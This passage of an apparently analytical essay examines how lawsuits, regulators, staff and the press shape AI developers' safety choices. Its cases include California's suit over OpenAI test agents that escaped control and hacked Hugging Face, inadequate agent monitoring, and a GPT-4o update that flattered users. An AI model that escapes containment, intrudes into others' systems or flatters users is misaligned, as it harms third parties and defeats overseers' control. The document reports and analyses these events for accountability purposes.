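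OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and later called it a "warning shot". California Attorney General Bonta argues that it was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its defences weren't good enough. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped.

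In judging whether OpenAI overrode a warning, it matters a lot whether the company ignored the signs or missed them. If someone there saw the signs and let the tests continue, that was a decision a court can examine. If nobody was looking at the logs, OpenAI may still have been negligent, but no leader rejected a warning.

After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This doesn't establish whether the researchers had asked for better monitoring before July, or who, if anyone, refused.

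Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about how carefully it supervised its tests and by letting its agents into other people's systems without permission. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance. The nuisance claim requires California to show an effect on a community or a considerable number of people. The best-known victim was a single company, but the state points to other incidents involving software repositories, websites and government databases, and to the risk that future ones will reach power grids or hospitals.

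The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes it as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI's models. The state says it got little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. A judge may have to decide whether the company's answers were adequate.

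OpenAI's public response is partly that every major AI developer has the same problem. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who says the suit appears to "single out" OpenAI, which has published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their own systems. The complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue is fair, but it is a weak answer to the accusation that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions.

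California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to return money or property that it acquired unfairly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the penalties would come to:

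80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Penalties for misleading statements could add much more, as they did in New Mexico's case against Meta, but the injunction probably matters most. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI's researchers also considered better monitoring important, and an injunction could make it a legal requirement. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

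### Which changes can the lawsuits take credit for?

Both companies changed a lot while people were suing them or preparing to. Comparing when the changes and lawsuits happened is a first check on whether a lawsuit could have caused the changes.

| Change | When | Had anyone sued over it? | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much | April 2025 | No | Users complained and mocked it |
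| OpenAI announces parental controls | 2 September 2025 | Yes, the Raines a week earlier | Attorneys general were reviewing its restructuring |
| Character.AI stops under-18s from having open-ended chats | November 2025 | Yes, Garcia a year earlier | Regulators' questions and a new California law |
| OpenAI promises to report credible threats | After the February 2026 shooting | Most of the 41 suits came later | The Canadian government and the press |
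| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | Yes, several families | Few people still used it |
| OpenAI strengthens its monitoring and isolates its tests | From August 2026 | California sued in November | The attack itself and letters from attorneys general |

A developer can correct a mistake without a court order, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its April 2025 ChatGPT update within days. OpenAI admitted afterwards that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had wrongly decided to release the update anyway because users in trials seemed to like it. But the fault was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT, so users could object immediately. They couldn't have done so if it had appeared only in private conversations with a few vulnerable people.

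OpenAI announced the parental controls so soon after the Raine suit that it had probably started work on them earlier, though the lawsuit may have affected the timing of the announcement. OpenAI also needed two attorneys general to approve its restructuring, and they wrote to it that week about "serious concerns" over safety. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that Bonta wanted a response within days or weeks. Their letter cited the Raine suit, so the case may have influenced OpenAI more by giving officials a reason to press the company than by threatening it with damages. Another 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about children's safety the day before the Raines sued, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025).

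OpenAI would probably have retired GPT-4o within a year or two even without the families' lawsuits, though they made the model more expensive to keep. The company had already tried to retire it in August 2025, before any of the families had sued, but brought it back within days after paying users protested. When OpenAI finally removed the model, it said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

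Garcia's suit has a better claim to having changed a company's conduct. Character.AI limited the activity she had complained about while it was still defending her case and others, at a cost to a business with many teenage users. The company cited regulators' questions and news reports, and her suit had prompted some of those reports. But legislation may also have influenced the decision, since California had passed a law on companion chatbots only weeks earlier and members of Congress were proposing to ban them for children.

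Of the changes in the table, only the promise to report credible threats seems to reverse the decision OpenAI's reviewers allegedly opposed. OpenAI made that promise mainly because reporters revealed the decision and a government could pass laws against the company. The threat of lawsuits may also have helped, since OpenAI must have expected them after eight people died. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, so the company could change its policy without damaging its defence.

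The same reasoning applies to the safeguards that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had already promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. California can't take credit for those promises, but an injunction would stop OpenAI from abandoning them once attention fades.

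So far, the state's legal powers have clearly produced new information. During Bonta's investigation, OpenAI told his office about the 80 losses of control, which NPR reports is more than the company had ever disclosed publicly. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, they are not confirmed attacks, and the state says it still lacks most of the details. The families' lawsuits don't seem to have forced any comparable disclosure yet. If Judge Corley opens the Tumbler Ridge chat records, the public could see what OpenAI's reviewers were reacting to in June 2025, but it would still need the company's internal messages to learn who overruled them.

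## What have campaigns, staff and the press changed at AI developers without a court?

The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge may wait years to see its internal messages. Users, reporters and employees have sometimes made an AI developer change its behavior within days, although they had no legal power over it. Four episodes give some idea of how much they can achieve. Two involved products that OpenAI's own testers or advisers had doubts about, and the other two were about secrecy.

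### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

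Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company relied on its automated tests and user trials, which had good results. It hadn't told the testers to look for flattery, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. It also had no specific test for flattery, though its staff had discussed the risk for a while.

This is a weak example of a company overriding its testers, because they had a hunch rather than a finding. If a company held back every update that felt odd to someone, it would release very few.

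Users soon complained that the model was too flattering, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was also monitoring its own data that weekend, so it might have noticed the problem without the complaints. The correction was easy because OpenAI still had the old version.

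OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. If it has kept that promise, a tester's hunch now has more influence on launch decisions than it did in April 2025. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has, because they never hear about launches that testers have stopped.

Users don't always press for the safer option, either. That August they made OpenAI bring GPT-4o back.

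### Adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who verified their age. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he hadn't warned his staff and that OpenAI had introduced a council of outside wellbeing experts only hours earlier. The announcement drew a lot of criticism, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, describes Altman as defiant.

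All eight members of the council objected to the plan when they discussed it with OpenAI in January 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. They thought people could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead.

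The worry about minors was easy to put into numbers. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software that at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so the error could have let in:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that no system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

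OpenAI overrode a unanimous and specific warning from experts it had chosen itself. About two months later, in early March, it postponed the launch of adult mode, saying it wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users" (Android Authority, 2026). Later that month the Journal revealed the council's objection, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely.

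The Journal's story can't have caused the first March delay, because it came afterwards. OpenAI had already missed its original date of December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on the core product, according to Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. The final decision had several other possible causes, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) sets out:

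- Engineers struggled to make the models write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios.
- Some employees doubted that the project suited OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors didn't see why the company should risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".
- OpenAI was cutting back on consumer products, and had closed its video app, Sora, that same week.

The Next Web suggests the investors may have been decisive. This is plausible, since the advisers' objections in January hadn't stopped the project. But the investors' worry about OpenAI's reputation came partly from the press and the courts. OpenAI had told them that week that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the biggest risks to its business. Public pressure may have done more by worrying investors than by persuading Altman.

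Speaking up inside OpenAI may have been risky. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed adult mode, was later fired. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI says it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not over her opposition.

For now, the advisers have the result they wanted. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that adult mode still had no launch date. OpenAI says it wants long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before it decides, so it could still release the feature.

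### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, left that spring and refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

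The news site Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May. The next day Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he hadn't known about the threat to do so, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and his signature. On 23 May, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would release them from the promise and let them keep their equity.

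Former employees are among the few people who can say what a developer's reviewers advised, and these agreements kept them quiet. As far as the public knows, though, this case involved no safety review to override.

Altman said OpenAI had already been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month. The company also urgently needed to reassure its staff, because Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of its long-term AI safety team, had resigned that week. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Still, new paperwork for employees who left later wouldn't have freed those who had already signed, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have released them so quickly without Vox's articles.

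The release let former employees criticise OpenAI, but they still couldn't disclose its confidential information. Someone who leaves can now say, for example, that the company ignores its safety team, but can't simply publish the team's report.

### The missing Gemini report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to explain how outsiders such as governments helped test them. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company also seemed to have broken a 2023 promise to the White House.

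Google said it had tested the model but hadn't published a report because the release was "experimental", although anyone could use it for free. On 16 April it published a short model card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests. According to TIME, Google added the details on 28 April in a 17-page update.

People had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34 days before they could read about its hacking tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the dangerous level itself.

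PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. Its volunteers also wrote to their members of parliament, and 60 UK legislators signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, on 29 August. That letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which governments and outside groups test each model and when.

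The timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* shows that Google published its safety reports before the protest, so the campaign didn't prompt them. Reporters' questions in early April about the missing report may have helped, but Google had said it would publish a model card once it moved beyond the experimental version, and it did so on the day the next version came out.

The legislators got some answers. Google had previously avoided saying whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release, and that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google also insisted it was keeping its promises.

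Google did better in November 2025, when the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro was available on launch day and The Stack linked to it. But the report described outside tests by unnamed "third party evaluator(s)", and the blogger thezvi complained that readers couldn't check who they were. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms as testers of Gemini 3.

The campaign may have encouraged Google to publish on time, but new laws may have too. Google had signed the EU's code of practice that summer, and California had passed SB 53 in September. The Gemini 3 report uses the EU's term "systemic risk".

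### What outsiders can see

| | How outsiders found out | What the change cost the company | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | They used ChatGPT | Very little | 3 days |
| Adult mode | Altman announced it, and reporters revealed the advisers' objection | A product with little expected profit | About 2 months after the objection |
| Exit agreements | A former employee and leaked documents | Almost nothing | 6 days after the first article |
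| Gemini 2.5 Pro's report | Google launched the model without one | Some staff time and embarrassment | 22 days for a short report, 5 months for the testers' names |

None of these changes required a developer to withdraw its best model or let a rival get ahead, so the four episodes don't show what would happen if a safety team wanted a developer to do either. The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring won a bigger concession, but two attorneys general could have blocked that deal.

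Outsiders also need to see a problem before they can complain about it, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025. If Larkmoor's researchers warn that a test environment isn't secure and the company runs the test anyway, its customers won't notice anything unusual. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's internal network, the public might never have heard what they did.

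A safety report published at launch can come too late, because a developer may have been using the model internally for months by then. Staff are best placed to apply pressure over dangers that arise during training and testing.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories in early August at 1,324.

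In the statement, staff and management jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a joint request to a government is very different from staff pressing their employer to follow a safety review.

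The modest request probably attracted more signatures. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement played down the danger. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* defends the vague wording because it let people who disagree about the risk sign the same text. But the statement didn't ask developers to do anything, so none of them can be accused of ignoring it.

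OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but the attack explains this much better than the statement does. Altman said the attack had forced the pause, and he was already discussing it publicly by the day after the statement appeared. OpenAI's own safety framework may also have contributed. Some outside experts thought the agents had reached the "critical" level of danger, at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Nolan wrote. It also announced pauses in August and September, both after incidents with its agents.

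The statement may still have made pausing easier, because Altman could tell investors that his chief scientist and the head of his main rival shared the same worry. Politicians, though, could point to the incidents. On 4 September the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws cited reports that AI agents had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and urged developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

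Employees could apply much more pressure than they did in July. thezvi quotes a count from the day the statement came out that put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired, and he was back within five days. No group of that size seems to have made a similar threat over a rejected safety review. The staff who wanted Altman back also had a financial motive, because his firing had put a lucrative sale of their shares in doubt. Employees who threatened to quit over a safety review would probably put their own shares at risk.

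## Can the threat of lawsuits make safety reviews worse?

A company's lawyers may also want its staff to keep quiet about a danger. The engineers' report on the Northfield battery would be a plaintiff's best evidence, so Northfield would have a stronger defense in court if nobody had written it.

The threat of lawsuits discourages safety reviews most at the companies most likely to override them. Suppose Northfield's chief executive hasn't yet decided whether to test the battery in hot weather. Fifty fires over ten years would cost the company $50 million in compensation. If juries saw a report that had predicted the fires and added $7 million in punitive damages to each claim, the total would be $400 million. Once the report exists, the extra $350 million is a good reason to follow it. But a chief executive who expects to ship the battery regardless can avoid that extra cost by never ordering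 the test.

Northfield could also have the engineers report their findings orally, or have its lawyers commission the work. Legal privilege, which the tobacco companies relied on, protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The owner of a burned house could still question an engineer under oath about how hot the battery got, if she knew which engineer to ask. If companies often did these things, overrides would become rarer simply because there would be fewer reviews to override.

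### How mock jurors treat a risk analysis

The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish companies for weighing lives against costs. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a story about a carmaker. The company had decided not to spend $40 million, or $400 a car, on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths. The participants learned that a court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, then said whether they would add punitive damages and how much. In a follow-up described in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002), another 206 people read two further versions.

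| What the company had done | Would award punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the highway safety regulator then did | No fewer | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
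| Analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on a life, $3 million, received the harshest punishment. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) suggests that jurors treated that figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it.

But 85% of the jurors also wanted to punish the company that did no analysis, and a company that did the analysis and explained why it was useful fared no worse. None of these versions describes an override, in which engineers recommend a fix and executives refuse it. The experiments therefore show that a well-meant calculation can backfire, which is a better argument for protecting such calculations than for protecting executives who ignore a warning.

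MacCoun objects in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that individual jurors' answers may not predict what a jury would do, because real juries deliberate. Exxon, which was fighting a $5 billion punitive award, sponsored a related study that Viscusi co-wrote, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

Judges can also reduce or overturn what juries award. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a Chevrolet that caught fire, after seeing an analysis that put the value of preventing fuel fires at about $2.20 per new car. The judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion. An appeals court later threw out $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a door latch. According to Viscusi, the company could have fixed the latch for 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 in tooling. Executives deciding what to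 put in writing may remember the original awards better than the reductions.

### Forbidden words at General Motors

GM later gave its staff a memo listing words and phrases to avoid in their reports, including "defect", "dangerous", "deathtrap", "you're toast" and even "safety". Viscusi suspects that GM and other carmakers learned from earlier verdicts to avoid frank discussion of risk. He found no recent risk analyses by GM, but admits that nobody has established the link with lawsuits.

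Another possible explanation is that a reporting law discourages candour, much as the threat of a lawsuit can. US carmakers must tell the highway safety regulator about a safety defect within five days of identifying it, so an engineer who writes "defect" may trigger that deadline as well as help a future plaintiff.

In GM's case the silence was expensive. Some of its ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. In 2005 a manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents a car, plus $400,000 for machinery. By 2007 GM put the cost of a recall at $100 million, but it didn't tell the regulator until 2014. It attributed 13 deaths to the switch, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims. Using the $9.1 million that the US transport department assigned to a life, Viscusi calculates what preventing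 even the first 13 was worth:

13 × $9.1 million = $118 million

The regulator could fine GM only $35 million, but in 2015 the company paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. Careful wording didn't protect GM in the end, though it may have helped the employees who avoided responsibility for years.

### Meta's virtual reality research

The clearest recent allegations come from six current and former Meta researchers, who made disclosures to Congress in September 2025 about the company's virtual reality products. According to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), they alleged that after congressional scrutiny in 2021, the year of Frances Haugen's leak, Meta had lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research. The Sun (2025) reports their claim that the lawyers wanted plausible deniability about harm to young users.

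Senators then wrote to Meta about the researchers' documents. Their letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office, says Meta's legal staff cited "regulatory concerns" as a reason to refuse research proposals, and that these concerns included avoiding actual knowledge that children were using the platform. US children's privacy law puts extra duties on a general-audience service once it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, so if the allegation is true, the law gave Meta a reason to avoid finding out.

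Meta denies the allegations and called the Senate hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline. It also said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. The allegations and Meta's account could both be partly true, because lawyers can approve a study after removing its most awkward question.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in a separate case that Meta couldn't use privilege to withhold some of its lawyers' advice about research on teenagers. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which had also opened the tobacco companies' files. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling should make companies a little less confident that sending research through lawyers will keep it secret.

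### Are AI developers writing less down?

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has cancelled a safety test, or claimed legal privilege over one, because of a lawsuit. Developers have disclosed less in some respects. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a study led by Stanford researchers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. But the researchers changed the questions between those years, and any real decline could be due to commercial secrecy rather than lawsuits.

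Cybersecurity offers closer evidence. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a hack, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a report at all, because customers who sued might obtain it. AI developers use similar specialists, and lawyers could easily give the same advice about a test that went wrong.

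OpenAI has nevertheless been fairly frank at times. For example, in response to a subpoena, it told California's attorney general how often it had lost control of its agents, and California then sued. The state had good reasons to sue, but a lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

### Why ignorance is a poor defence

A company can be negligent for failing to test. US courts expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know, so the owner of a burned house could call a battery engineer to testify that any competent company tests its batteries in the heat. The owner would still have to show that the test would have found the fault, and without a report she would probably not get punitive damages. So the risk of liability for not testing removes only part of Northfield's incentive to stay ignorant.

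It works less well against AI developers, because experts haven't agreed on which tests a careful developer runs. For example, OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a plaintiff would have struggled to show that all its competitors had one.

Legislators can instead make the review compulsory. The new state laws and the EU's AI Act require the largest developers to assess certain catastrophic risks, even if they would rather not know the results. But a developer can do the minimum and have lawyers edit every sentence. These laws also do little about dangers that nobody has listed yet, which researchers are more likely to find if they can ask awkward questions freely.

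### Protecting people who report problems

US aviation has a system that protects candour without giving companies general immunity. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived, but the warning never reached the pilots who died.

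In 1976 the aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes aren't protected.

The regulator gives up the chance to punish some careless pilots, and the reports can't show how common a problem is because reporting is voluntary. AI developers could copy much of this scheme for near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment without doing harm. The scheme would suit an engineer who misconfigured the test better than an executive who read a warning and ignored it.

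Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also gives companies some protection, because it keeps plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. The jury loses some useful evidence, but a plaintiff can still mention Northfield's redesign for other purposes, such as proving that it was possible if the company denies it. Many courts don't extend the rule to the investigation that led to the improvement, and the rule doesn't cover a review written before the accident.

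Viscusi proposes to protect those earlier reviews. If a company analysed a safety feature using the government's methods and its value for a life, and found that the cost exceeded the benefit, the company could show the analysis to a jury, but the plaintiff couldn't introduce it separately. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company still left it out, the company would lose this protection.

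This would fit Northfield well. The redesign is worth its cost on the engineers' figures, so the plaintiff could still use their report. If the report had also counted deaths in power cuts, the redesign might not have been worth its cost, and the report would then have been protected. But a company can choose assumptions that make the fix look too expensive, and the plaintiff may never get to show the jury how it did so. The scheme would also work badly for AI, because it relies on the same disputed estimates of catastrophic risk as Weil's punitive damages.

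Another option is to protect companies that pass an outside audit. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. It didn't pass that year. A developer would have had a reason to show the auditors its worst results, but injured people could have lost their claims because of an auditor's mistake. The auditors would also have competed for the developers' business, which would have given them a reason to be lenient.

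### When the lawsuit attacks the experts

People can also sue an agency that followed its experts. The FDA approved the abortion pill mifepristone in 2000 and required three visits to a doctor. According to Justia's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the agency relaxed its restrictions in 2016 and stopped enforcing the initial in-person visit in 2021. Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued, and in April 2023 a Texas judge suspended the 2000 approval, relying partly on studies that their publisher later retracted.

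An appeals court kept the pill on the market but would have restored the older restrictions. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it didn't decide whether the FDA had been right. DLA Piper's *What's it to you?* (2024) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's point that a desire "to make a drug less available for others" didn't entitle the plaintiffs to sue.

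Louisiana brought a new case in October 2025, arguing that the pill's arrival by post undermined its abortion ban and cost its Medicaid programme money. According to PhillyVoice's *Supreme Court preserves access to abortion drug via telehealth* (2026), the state also claimed that the FDA had too little evidence to end in-person dispensing and had acted for "avowedly political reasons". The Plan B plaintiffs had made much the same accusation against the FDA, and a judge agreed with them. Courts have to allow such claims to catch a real override, even though opponents of a sound decision can make them too.

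On 1 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court restored the requirement that mifepristone be dispensed in person nationwide. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling briefly, then on 14 May extended the suspension for as long as the case continues. The FDA took no position there, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds mail access to abortion pill mifepristone for now*, so two manufacturers had to defend the agency's rule. NHPR's *The Supreme Court keeps abortion pill mifepristone available by telehealth* (2026) reports that former FDA leaders also supported the rule and warned that the Fifth Circuit's ruling would upend the drug approval system. An expert finding is much easier to attack in court when the agency's current leaders don't want to defend it.

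In September the Fifth Circuit judges questioned whether Louisiana had standing either, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*. They apparently hadn't ruled by mid-October. Strict standing rules, which prevent many people from suing to enforce a safety review, have so far protected the FDA's decisions on mifepristone. If Congress let anyone sue over a drug they were worried about, it would help both the critics of aducanumab and the opponents of mifepristone.

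The FDA is also reviewing the pill's safety again and expects to finish by March 2027 (Ferrarin, 2026, *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*). Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Gears Up for Post-Midterm Crackdown on Abortion Drug* calls the review a pretext for new restrictions. The FDA says it will decide after seeing the results. If it restores in-person dispensing, supporters of the pill could sue under the APA and cite the agency's earlier findings.

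### Subpoenas to critics

Companies can also use lawsuits to put pressure on their critics. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home at dinner time. OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

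OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was involved. Encode says Musk doesn't fund it. Asking about Musk was reasonable, since he was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor. OpenAI had a less obvious need for Encode's messages about SB 53, a bill that Encode supported and OpenAI had lobbied against. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

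Calvin said he didn't hand over the documents. A judge can cancel or narrow a subpoena that is too broad, but a small group first has to pay a lawyer to object. Johnston also said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of the dispute, which could make it riskier for the group to publish criticism.

Despite the subpoenas, both groups publicly criticised OpenAI over SB 53 the following year. The effect on people with less support is harder to measure. A former employee who knows a safety review was overridden might decide not to call a campaign group whose messages OpenAI could later demand.
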